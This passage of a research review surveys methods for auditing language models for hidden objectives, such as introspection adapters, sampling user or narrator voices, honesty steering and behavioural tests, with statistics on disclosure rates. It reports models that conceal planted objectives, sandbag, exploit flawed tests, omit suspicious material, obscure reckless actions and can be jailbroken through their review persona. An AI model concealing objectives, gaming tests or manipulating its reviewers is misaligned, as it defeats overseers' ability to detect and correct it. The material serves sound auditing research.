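averaged over the chosen layers, where h is the model's activity while answering. The first term keeps the answers fluent. The second pushes the activity towards the behaviour direction until their cosine similarity reaches η. The third keeps it close to a direction s that separates describing a behaviour in English from performing it. Without that term, a model pushed hard enough towards French simply starts answering in French.

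The researchers asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour.

| | Introspection adapter | Task-specific adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per question | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Share of all answers that invented a behaviour | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Two controls suggest that the new adapter depends on what the model has learned. Replacing v with a random direction of the same length produced no correct reports in 500 answers. The researchers also trained adapters on five stages of a model learning to switch to French after a trigger. The success rate stayed at or below 0.08 while the model had barely learned the behaviour, and jumped above 0.5 once it had. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so the adapter wasn't only repeating what was in the data. However, they ran this check on only one behaviour.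 The training prompts for the model that puts poison in fish recipes are all about recipes, and even an untrained model's activity would reflect that.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also argue that the reports go beyond the training data. A model trained to give absurd answers to trivia questions said that it tends to say untrue things, which is true of its wider behaviour. But anyone who read the data would probably suspect this. Human raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports that the automatic judge had classed as broad. The reports are less reliable about when a behaviour occurs. For example, a model may correctly say that it switches to French but make up what triggers the switch.

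They compared their method with *Split Personality Training* on the French-switching model. By the usual measure, the second voice succeeded on 44 of 100 questions and the task-specific adapter on 90. When they required the matching text to mention French or France, the scores fell to 0 and 85. The 44 apparent successes were vague admissions, for example that the model behaves differently on different topics. The automatic judge had counted these as descriptions of the hidden behaviour.

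The comparison is preliminary, as Kutsyk and Zieliński acknowledge, and it puts the second voice at a disadvantage. Its adapter was trained on general reviews from ordinary Qwen, and the questions didn't contain the trigger, so the second voice usually had no French to review. The competing adapter was built from the French data. The result shows that a model trained to find fault with itself can report faults that fit almost any model, but it doesn't show which method is better overall.

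### A model that resists

None of these experiments used a model that was trying to keep its objective through the honesty training. The models had learned to deny things when questioned, but they often revealed them in other contexts. When Wang and colleagues showed their five models transcripts and asked which contained falsehoods, the models ranked a lie as more likely to be false than an honest answer 82% of the time on average, or 88% after the best honesty intervention. The researchers made little effort to build models that lie consistently, and such a model would presumably lie on this test too.

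Supervised fine-tuning does block one form of resistance. In reinforcement learning, a model could keep confession from being reinforced by never confessing. This doesn't work in supervised fine-tuning, because the model learns from confessions the researchers write, regardless of what it would have said.

The model could still learn a narrower rule than intended. All 770 conversations used by Li and colleagues fit the rule of admitting to anything the model believes is false, but they also fit the rule of admitting only to wrong answers to school questions, so the loss is the same for both. When Li and colleagues trained their model only on the admissions, it learned something close to the narrow rule without trying to resist the training. A model that understood the purpose of the training might learn the narrow rule more reliably, though nobody has tested this.

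The second voice can also learn from the labels to approve replies that pursue the model's objective, if the outside reviewer misses the objective in the training examples. *Split Personality Training* avoided this by leaving out topics related to reward hacking, but an auditor could do that only if they already knew roughly what the objective was. Training on replies from a model without the objective also avoids the problem, and it worked equally well on the Llama copy. A developer might use an earlier version of its model for this, if confident that the objective arose later.

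The second voice can also be manipulated, because it reads the conversation. An automated attacker that tried to make the assistant produce harmful content never fooled the review in 30 attempts. When it targeted the review itself, it succeeded after about four attempts, mostly with role-play about hypnosis. Adding a sentence in which the second voice notices a jailbreak protected a Qwen model for 50 attempts but didn't help a Gemma model. An assistant that knew about the review could put similar manipulative text in its own reply. The hope is that a model protecting its values from training wouldn't also protect a separate persona, but this hasn't been tested, and the honest-only persona didn't stay separate, which is a reason for doubt.

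The closest thing to a test against an opponent used two models that a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues found that with an introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of the models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for *AuditBench* models that don't sandbag. The adapter's training had included other sandbagging models, but none of the answers described what these two were actually doing. The red team had not prepared the two models for an adapter of this kind.

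## Confirming a disclosure and reading a silent result

With the introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues, even models that don't sandbag sometimes claimed to, so an auditor can't tell from one such answer whether the model sandbags. The same is true of a generated user message or a narration. Each is a lead that must be checked by testing what the model actually does.

An auditor can check a disclosure against the model's behaviour because a hidden objective, by definition, shapes that behaviour. If a narration claims that the travel assistant favours Norvane, the auditor can offer the assistant pairs of flights that differ only in the airline and count how often it recommends Norvane. The count doesn't depend on whether the model is willing or able to describe itself.

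### The users who worked at Anthropic

One *AuditBench* model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The agent therefore rarely identified the behaviour through ordinary conversation, and none of the tools for reading the model's internal activity helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues quote a user message that the model generated in a helper-written setting: "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The message may reflect the training data, but it isn't a confession, since it could also come from a model that insults Anthropic's staff or shares secrets with them.

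The settings themselves might also explain the result. The helper is told that the planted behaviour relates to general worries about AI safety and alignment, so many of its settings may concern AI research, and unmodified Llama might also generate researchers in them. Running the same settings on unmodified Llama would show how often it names Anthropic.

The agent put the generated messages into ordinary conversations and compared the replies with those that staff of other AI companies received. Its instructions from Sheshadri and colleagues ask for this kind of contrast. They tell it to try the suspected trigger, a close neighbour that changes one variable, an unrelated value from the same category, and a neutral baseline. For this model, an auditor could submit the same flawed research proposal four times and change only how the user introduces themselves:

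| The user claims to be | Praise if the model favours Anthropic's researchers | Praise if it favours all AI researchers | Praise if it flatters everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A researcher at OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| An accountant at a bank | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody in particular | No | No | Yes |

The first row can't distinguish the three explanations, although the lead suggests trying it. In the paper's current version, the agent named the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. Both models had the weaker concealment training.

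### Admissions from models with nothing to admit

Another *AuditBench* tool adds a steering vector that should make the model more honest, and shows the agent the steered reply next to the normal one. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have. The agent noticed that the two replies differed and investigated the false admission. The agent succeeded in 22.3% of runs with this tool and 35.5% without it.

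The way the vector was built probably explains the false admissions. It comes from a single pair of conversations, taken from Wang and colleagues, in which a user asks a parenting adviser whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The adviser's system prompt does tell it to dismiss them, which the adviser admits in one conversation and denies in the other. The vector is the difference in the model's internal activity at the end of the two replies. Because the honest reply is also the admission, the vector may push a model towards admitting a bad design whether or not it has one. Adding pairs in which the honest answer is a denial might help.

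Sheshadri and colleagues chose the vector's strength on twelve models that all had a planted behaviour, by checking how often the steered replies gave evidence of it and whether they stayed coherent. They included no model without a planted behaviour, so the tuning couldn't have shown how often the vector produces false admissions.

Prefills and changes of speaker can also produce false positives. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of Qwen3 8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicates that nobody reviews their replies. Under that condition, one copy ignores obvious dangers. For example, it recommends a hotel near the start line to a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years and asks where to stay before next month's marathon. Each copy has a control trained on the same kinds of user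 prompt, but always with a good answer.

Kane and colleagues tried five prefills and five raw-text prompts on all ten models, with 100 completions for each. A Claude model judged whether each completion revealed the behaviour. It flagged completions from the misbehaving models and their controls at indistinguishable rates.

The judge's instructions help explain why some of the controls' completions counted as disclosures. A completion counted if it acknowledged the behaviour in the model itself or in AI assistants generally, and any model that has read about flattering chatbots can write the second kind. Without the controls, the misbehaving models' completions would have looked like successful disclosures. Those models had learned from demonstrations alone, so they had no description of the behaviour to repeat, and the result is weak evidence about document-trained models.

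### Ruling out other explanations

The first remedy is to run the same prompts on the model as it was before fine-tuning, as with questions about its dispositions. A control like those of Kane and colleagues is better, because it has had similar training without acquiring the behaviour. If an *AuditBench* model differs from unmodified Llama, any part of its fine-tuning could be the cause, including the PRISM-4 role. Outside auditors will rarely have a matched control, but a developer could train one.

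A grader who knows which model is under suspicion may read more into its samples. The auditor can avoid this with blind grading, by mixing samples from both models and removing anything that shows which model wrote them. Kane and colleagues gave their judge the behaviour, the prompt and the completion, but not the model's name.

It also helps to have the grader score each sample against the suspected behaviour and several alternatives. If the samples match the alternatives just as well, they are too vague to support any of these behaviours. The vague admissions that counted as successes in Kutsyk and Zieliński's comparison would probably fail this check.

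The auditor should also write down the prediction before running the test, including the prompts, the comparison and the size of difference that would count. Otherwise it is easy to mistake a chance difference for a real one. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The *AuditBench* agent writes up a candidate as soon as a contrast shows a difference, and may submit ten candidates. That makes sense when the aim is to miss nothing, but each candidate then needs another test on new prompts. Kane and colleagues preregistered their criteria for selecting *AuditBench* models, including how clearly each model showed its behaviour compared with the untuned model.

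A behavioural test is harder when the auditor doesn't know what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues propose one that doesn't need the trigger. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a small random share p of the trainable weights. They then compare the resulting behaviour score e with the score when all the weights can change:

R = e(p) / e(1)

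A model that already shows the behaviour in some situations should need less change to show it everywhere, so its R should be higher. Researchers had searched Qwen3.6 35B for unwanted behaviours and found prompts that make it claim to have run code it never ran, but the search had not found angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models, including the one that favours Anthropic's researchers, from untuned Qwen3 14B.

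This test requires access to the weights or a suitable fine-tuning service, and the auditor must already suspect a behaviour to supply examples of it. A low R is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. All five misbehaving models were hard to train to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so when it believed nobody was checking. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives.

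### How much one hit is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden objective. A model with the objective reveals it in 1.2% of user turns, the rate for the original reward-model organism, and a model without it produces similar text in 0.3%. The 10% and the 0.3% are invented for this example. If the auditor draws one user turn and it is a hit, Bayes' theorem gives

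odds = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.012 / 0.003) ≈ 0.44

which is a probability of about 31%. The hit is four times as likely from a model with the objective, but the auditor should still think it more likely that the model doesn't have it.

In practice a hit usually comes from a larger batch, and the misses count as well. For k hits in n samples, the factor that multiplies the prior odds is

(0.012 / 0.003)ᵏ × (0.988 / 0.997)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

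One hit in 100 samples multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which raises the probability from 10% to 15%. Three hits in 250 raise it to 43%. An auditor who reports a striking sample should therefore also report how many other samples were drawn.

The content of a hit can matter more than the number of hits. Almost any model could generate a user who asks about hidden goals, but a user who mentions chocolate, decimal places and an Oxford study is much harder to explain without the objective or the documents behind it. If a model without the objective would write such a message once in 10,000 samples, one hit in 100 samples raises the probability to about 80%.

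Low rates are also hard to measure in the comparison model. If 250 samples from it contain no hits, its true rate could still be nearly 1.2%, about the same as the suspect model's. An auditor would need about 1,400 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.2% and 0.3% at the usual 5% significance level.

A behavioural test is usually a better use of the effort. Suppose a model with the objective passes a test 90% of the time and a model without it passes 5% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the model has the objective by 18, so after the single hit above it would raise the probability from 31% to 89%. This assumes the test is independent of the hit, so the test should use new prompts.

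### How much silence is worth

The earlier calculation for the two reward-model organisms extends to any disclosure rate r. For a 95% chance of at least one disclosure in n independent samples, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

| Disclosure rate | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of no hits in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 25 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 3% | 99 | 5% |
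| 1.2% | 249 | 30% |
| 0.3% | 998 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 90% |

The calculation also works in reverse. After n samples without a hit, the auditor can exclude, with 95% confidence, rates above about 3/n.

Sheshadri and colleagues drew 100 samples per method from the Llama copy of the reward-model organism. For each method, those samples rule out rates above about 3% if there were no hits, or above 5% to 6% if there were one or two. They can therefore rule out a rate as high as the original organism's 11.4% for narration, but not one as low as its 1.2% for user turns.

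The bound also applies only to the prompts the auditor tried. If one prompt in twenty gets a disclosure 24% of the time and the other nineteen never do, the average rate is 1.2%. An auditor who draws one sample from each of 100 randomly chosen prompts has a 30% chance of seeing no disclosure, as in the table. An auditor who picks one prompt at random and samples it 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing none, and further samples from that prompt won't help.

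In the Llama copy's interrogation test, Claude wrote a new conversation for each of the 100 attempts, so the test covered a wider range of prompts than repeatedly sampling one prompt would. But it tested only the assistant's replies, so we can't assume the result holds for narrations or user turns.

Even with varied prompts, silence has limited value if concealment training may have reached every voice. Suppose the auditor again starts at 10%, and thinks there is an even chance that a model with the objective would never disclose it by any of the available methods. For simplicity, suppose also that a model without the objective never produces a hit. However many samples come back silent, the probability can't fall below

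(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

To go lower, the auditor needs a method that doesn't rely on the model saying anything, such as a behavioural test.

### When the agent misses good evidence

An automated audit can also fail after the model has disclosed something useful. To distinguish this from a failure to elicit a disclosure, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the investigating agent. In one test, a classifier that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each output would point an auditor towards it. In another, a model read all the outputs at once and proposed ten possible behaviours. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

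One reason is that the agent didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. The helper-written version of raw text continuation reliably revealed some behaviours of the document-trained models, but with the plain version the agent found these in only about 15% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents often called even an effective tool only five to ten times. That many calls give a 6% to 11% chance of seeing at least one disclosure if the disclosure rate is 1.2%, and a 45% to 70% chance if it is 11.4%.

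Tools can also distract the agent, as the honesty vector did. Petri is an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with the model, and the investigating agent could read summaries of them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent did. In half of these runs, the agent's questions tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

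The effect depended on the behaviour. With Petri, the number of runs in which the agent identified the model rose from 17 to 41 of 64 for models that defer to users, but fell from 60 to 37 of 64 for models that care strongly about animal welfare.

In other runs, agents had the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. A tool for reading its internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes more cheerful as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

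The agent's instructions already included keeping several hypotheses active and running controlled comparisons, so better instructions may not be enough to close the gap. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow with more capable agents. The gap also affects how to interpret results for new tools. The introspection adapter's 59% success rate, for example, comes from the same kind of agent, so it partly measures how well the agent used the adapter.

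A developer can reduce these failures by fixing the number of samples in advance, instead of leaving it to the agent, and by giving all the outputs to a second model that hasn't seen the agent's hypotheses. If neither the agent nor the second model finds anything, the developer can at least use the sample count to work out which disclosure rates the audit could have detected.

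## Whether objectives that arise in training would be disclosed the same way

Almost every disclosure rate so far comes from a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way, but developers mostly want to find objectives that nobody chose. During reinforcement learning, for example, a coding model may earn a reward whenever its program passes the tests. If a program that doesn't work can easily pass some of those tests, the model may learn to aim for passing them whether or not its program works, while telling users that the job is done. Nobody would have written documents about that aim or trained the model to deny it.

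For such an objective to show in some voice v, such as the user's turn or a narration, the model has to be able to put it into words, and concealment must not have reached that voice. Write e for the chance that a sample would describe the objective if nothing suppressed the description, and cᵥ for the chance that concealment suppresses it in voice v. The disclosure rate is then

rᵥ = e · (1 − cᵥ)

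A naturally arising objective could differ from a planted one in both factors, and there are reasonable arguments in each direction.

### Why other voices might disclose it

Ordinary training also acts mainly on the assistant's replies, so any pressure to hide an objective should act there too, as it did in the model organisms.

That pressure is probably weaker, too. A developer who doesn't know that an objective exists can't build a dataset of interrogations about it like the *AuditBench* ones. A reward model that gives admissions of fault low scores may occasionally penalise a confession, but only if the assistant produces one. The difference between the Haiku and Llama organisms suggests that concealment carries over more to other voices when it is trained more thoroughly. If so, cᵥ should be lower for a natural objective than for most planted ones.

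There is also some reason to expect a high e. Unlike a taste for chocolate in recipes, many of the objectives that developers worry about already have names. Papers, news reports and forum threads describe models that tamper with tests or flatter their users, and recent models have been trained on more of these texts. If fine-tuning works by pushing a model towards a concept it already has, as Wang, Engels and colleagues propose for the gambling models, then rewarding a model for fooling tests might push it towards the concept of reward hacking. A narrator could then use that label even if no training text described this particular model.

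The same reading makes false positives more likely, because a narrator may blame reward hacking for any misreported work, whichever model is writing.

### Why they might stay silent

The behaviours that non-assistant personas have disclosed were mostly ones described in training documents. Sheshadri and colleagues gained almost nothing from any tool on models that were trained on demonstrations and had the stronger concealment.

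Reward supplies even less description than a demonstration does. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply y to a prompt x and receives a reward R, and training changes the weights in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where b is the average reward. The reward is a single number. The only words in the update are the model's own, and a program that fools its tests needn't include a sentence about why. Training of this kind makes the program more likely without making any description of the objective more likely.

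Reasoning models are a partial exception, because the reinforced output y can include the reasoning. If the model writes that it will target the tests and the resulting program earns a reward, training reinforces that sentence along with the program. The objective is then described, but only in the assistant's private reasoning.

The organisms may also be unusually easy to read because their fine-tuning was so narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms, including models that had learned false facts, harmful advice or a secret word. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

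δⱼ = average of (hⱼ of the tuned model − hⱼ of the original)

Adding δⱼ to an organism's internal activity as it answered ordinary requests made it write text like its training data. For example, a model trained to love cats, when steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, began writing about a cosy cat coffee. An auditing agent given such outputs and allowed five prompts of its own identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to internal activity did so for 39%.

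Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When they removed the direction δⱼ, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on ordinary web text. Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent's average grade rose above the grade for naming the core topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the small Llama model. Broad fine-tuning in the style of chat training left few or no traces.

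These are measurements of internal activity, but a constant bias towards one subject should also affect generated text, particularly when little else constrains it, as in an opening user message or a continuation of "Dear". The simulated users who claimed to work at Anthropic may be an example. Production training mixes many tasks, so an objective that arose there might not make simulated users or generated documents favour any subject an auditor would notice. This is a bigger problem for open-ended sampling than for a narration that already describes the odd behaviour.

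The model organisms also conceal their objectives only because training penalised disclosure. A more capable model could conceal an objective because disclosing it would prompt the developers to remove it, and it would have the same reason not to confess when writing the user's turn. *The persona selection model*, by researchers at Anthropic, leaves open whether models will remain persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, and how anyone would notice if they didn't. *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask*, a LessWrong post, argues that what an alignment technique changes depends on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains, which nobody has established.

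Even if only the assistant persona has the objective, other personas might also conceal it. In a short LessWrong post, Clément Dumas discusses an Anthropic experiment in which, on one interpretation, Claude's persona steers text outside the assistant's turn towards the outcome it prefers. He compares this to stories written by language models in which a character writes in a magic book that is supposed to influence the plot. What the character writes does influence the plot, because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. An assistant's reply is likewise part of the context for the next user message, and could shape what the simulated user asks about.

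No one has clearly demonstrated a model protecting an objective in this way. The model would have to do this while writing as someone else, usually without reasoning first.

### Censored models

Chinese developers, rather than auditing researchers, trained their open-weight models to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. Since e is high for these facts, the models are a good test of how far the concealment extends.

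For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (March 2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics. They kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, using ten to choose prompts and 90 for the test. GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics, supplied the correct answers. The researchers extracted more than 1,500 facts from its responses, and kept a fact only if it came up at least three times in 20 responses and another model confirmed it.

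They sampled ten replies per question with each method. A grader scored each reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked it against every fact. A fact counted as recovered if the ten replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

| Method | Average score, Qwen3 32B | Average score, Qwen3 VL 8B | Facts recovered, 32B | Facts recovered, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
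| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 17.2 | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| User's turn with a prefill | 37.9 | 15.5 | 53.6% | 18.4% |
| Assistant prefill | 53.4 | 23.1 | 77.4% | 36.7% |
| Raw text continuation | 62.9 | 34.8 | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Sixteen example answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 25.8 | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data | 52.0 | 40.2 | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 94.0 | 97.8% | 97.8% |

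Raw text continuation and example answers worked best on the larger model. Fine-tuning worked better than either on the smaller one. On both models, having the model write the user's turn worked worse than asking the question directly.

The raw text was strongly leading. It introduced a conversation between a user and a "censored Chinese AI system", gave the question and an evasive answer, and then began an analysis. According to the analysis, the answer followed the official line and a more objective AI would have replied differently. The prompt ended with "Unbiased AI:". This is close to third-person narration, and the model filled the new role well. The model often included false claims too, but presented them as what a censored model would say. Writing such a prompt requires some idea of what the model conceals, as do the study's custom openings for the user's turn.

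Casademunt and colleagues describe mundane failures behind the poor result for the user's turn, which could be mistaken for evidence that censorship had spread to the user persona. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words. The larger one usually finished the user's sentence and then wrote the assistant's answer without ending the turn, and that answer was nearly always censored.

The fact counts fit this description. When the smaller model wrote as the user, the share of contradicted facts fell from 43.8% to 20.7% and the share that never came up rose from 29.8% to 60.9%, so the simulated users mostly said nothing relevant. In one published example from the larger model, the simulated user says that the government has allegedly replaced Uyghur with Mandarin in schools, which the assistant had left out. The study therefore shows that user-turn sampling can fail on a production model,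 but it doesn't show that the user persona conceals information.

In Cywiński's earlier study of models with planted secrets, the methods ranked almost in reverse. User-turn sampling did best on all three secrets, while filling the prompt with examples barely helped. The comparison isn't exact, because the base models differ and the earlier examples showed assistants giving away secrets, while the new ones were the model's own correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Still, the best method for a planted secret may not be the best for concealment that came about in another way.

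Some of the successful methods seem to work by disrupting concealment rather than by encouraging honesty. Even adding random chat exchanges to the prompt made the answers more honest, perhaps because the censorship training consisted mostly of single questions. Fine-tuning on a standard set of chat instructions also helped, although fine-tuning on DeepSeek's answers to the same questions made the model less honest. These results support the argument that ordinary training produces less thorough concealment than training designed by auditors.

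The two best methods that need no access to the weights also worked on much larger models. The table gives the share of facts recovered over ten replies.

| Model | Ordinary question | Raw text continuation | Sixteen example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

These models reasoned before answering both the ordinary questions and the prompts with examples. DeepSeek R1's reasoning often mentioned that the user had asked a wide range of factual questions, which seems to have made it more willing to answer a sensitive one.

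Casademunt and colleagues also had the two smaller Qwen models check their own replies. In one version, they presented the reply as another model's and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they asked the assistant directly whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. They scored both versions by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful replies the model flagged and the share of truthful ones it passed, so guessing scores 50%.

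| | Reply presented as another model's | Assistant asked about its own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 86.3% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 83.2% | 34.4% |

Reluctance to admit fault explains only part of the gap. When asked about its own replies, Qwen3 32B flagged 78% of the untruthful ones, compared with 81% otherwise, but it also wrongly confessed to 27% of the truthful ones, up from 8%. The smaller model admitted fault more often for truthful replies (52%) than for untruthful ones (21%), so its confessions were misleading.

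Models can also favour their own work when judging it, though newer models may do so less. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated transcripts noticeably higher when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An auditor can avoid both problems by removing the model's name and presenting the transcript as someone else's.

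The study gives good reason to think that concealment in production models can be largely confined to the assistant's ordinary replies, but it can't show that an accidental objective would be disclosed as easily. Developers trained the censorship deliberately, as auditing researchers train concealment into their model organisms. The censored facts appear in many pretraining documents, so the model can describe them in any voice. The researchers' selection of questions also favoured those the model sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused. The results are therefore evidence about cᵥ, but e for an unnamed objective remains unknown.

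### A production model that left things out

Anthropic has used non-assistant personas to investigate concealment that nobody deliberately trained into a model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic describes two occasions when early versions withheld something from a simulated user.

In one, the assistant searched the web for news about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. An automated auditor invented search results, which the user couldn't see, in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The assistant left this out and wrote a cheerful summary of progress in the field based on what it already knew.

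In the other case, a formatting error by the auditor caused the assistant to see two versions of the same file, one with harmless advice and one explaining how to escape containment and avoid retraining. The assistant told the user only about the harmless version.

Anthropic's researchers then had the model continue each transcript as the user, or continue a document that analysed the transcript. In the search-results case, 12 of 30 sampled analyses described the reply as potentially uncooperative or deceptive. One simulated user asked whether the search had returned anything surprising, then added a note claiming to be a researcher who had planted the stories as a test. In the file case, none of the analyses mentioned a problem, but 5 of 10 simulated users were noticeably concerned. That rose to all 10 when the researchers began the user's turn with "Why are you".

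These rates are far higher than the 1.2% of user turns from the Haiku organism, but the task was easier. The transcript included both the hidden material and the assistant's answer, so a careful reader could spot the omission without knowing anything about the model. The phrase "Why are you" also makes a complaint more likely. Anthropic reports no comparison with harmless transcripts, and simulated users often complain even about correct answers.

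Another example in the same card shows how easily the method can raise a false alarm. The researchers sampled an analysis of a harmless role-play in which the assistant helped someone practise for a call-centre job. The analysis discussed whether the role-play was deceptive, then concluded that nothing was wrong.

Most of the analyses, and some of the simulated users, described the hidden material as a prompt injection, which is text planted in a tool's output to manipulate the model. The model's internal activity matched this description. Features associated with prompt injections and with ignoring them were active, as was one for holding back one's true thoughts. The pattern also appeared in some ordinary reinforcement learning transcripts, including one where the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

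Anthropic concluded that training against prompt injections had probably taught the model to omit suspicious material without saying so. Non-assistant personas therefore revealed a disposition that came from ordinary training, and independent evidence supported their account of it. But this isn't a clear case of a hidden objective. Anthropic doesn't report asking the assistant about the omission, so we don't know whether the assistant would have denied it.

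Persona sampling has since become part of Anthropic's routine testing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another published summary of the Mythos Preview card from April 2026, describes 2,300 investigation sessions per model, based on about 1,150 written scenarios. The investigating model can prefill the assistant's turn and sample from other roles. Another model scores the target's behaviour on about 30 dimensions. These scores don't show how much each method of questioning contributed.

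According to the abstract of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), the tools Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment included some for reading the model's internal activity. These could matter more when the model has no description of its objective that a persona could repeat.

The Mythos Preview card also reports more serious concealment. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reports that the model occasionally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and that in rare cases earlier versions apparently obscured what they had done. This suggests that training can unintentionally produce concealment, at least of individual actions.

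### Models that exploit their rewards

A model that learned to exploit its reward during reinforcement learning is the closest natural counterpart to the reward-model organism. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the task instead of solving it. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this and disavowed cheating when asked, so asking a model whether it would cheat could give a misleading answer. The disavowals don't show that the models were hiding an objective, since the models may only have been repeating what an assistant is supposed to say.

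Agents often reveal more in what they write while working. *BAITBENCH* (2026) puts optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks and measures how often agents take them. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 took them in 51% to 58% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67% to 71%, depending on the software the model worked through. Across the study, two judges agreed that 681 runs involved reward hacking, and a third model classified what the agents had written in those runs.

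In 291 of the runs, or 42.7%, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In another 113 it questioned whether the method was valid. These 404 runs make up 59.3% of the total. In most of the rest, the agent discussed only whether its result would generalise or had overfitted the data.

The 291 runs can't be classed as either confessions or denials. An agent that treats the shortcut as good engineering may deny cheating, then describe the shortcut in detail when asked how it got its score. An auditor should therefore ask what the model does to score well before asking whether that is acceptable.

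These agents were describing work they had just done, which doesn't require the behavioural self-awareness needed to describe a disposition in a new conversation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to testing that self-awareness. It trained models of several sizes on coding tasks with an exploitable evaluator, then used direct questions to measure how well each model had learned to represent the evaluator. The smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, scored 0.10 and exploited the evaluator 8% of the time. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and exploited it 45% to 50% of the time.

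So a model can learn something about its evaluator from reward, and reveal it when questioned, even if nobody has described the evaluator's flaw in words. This is some evidence against a very low e. But larger models are better at both finding exploits and answering questions, so the association between the two abilities doesn't show that one depends on the other.

Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest on the questions, at 0.82, but its exploitation rate of 48% was lower than that of the other instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that safety training partly suppresses the exploiting without removing the knowledge. A model's ability to explain how to fool an evaluator therefore gives an auditor weak evidence that it aims to do so. To disclose the objective, the model would also have to say what it tends to do with that knowledge.

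### An experiment to settle the question

The most direct experiment would train copies of one base model to exploit flawed tests, using different methods. Some copies would learn this from reward alone, on coding tasks with flawed tests. Others would learn it from documents about the assistant, plus enough practice to exploit the flaw equally often. A control group would do the same reinforcement learning with the tests fixed. The base model should have at least 7 billion parameters, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely learned to exploit its evaluator.

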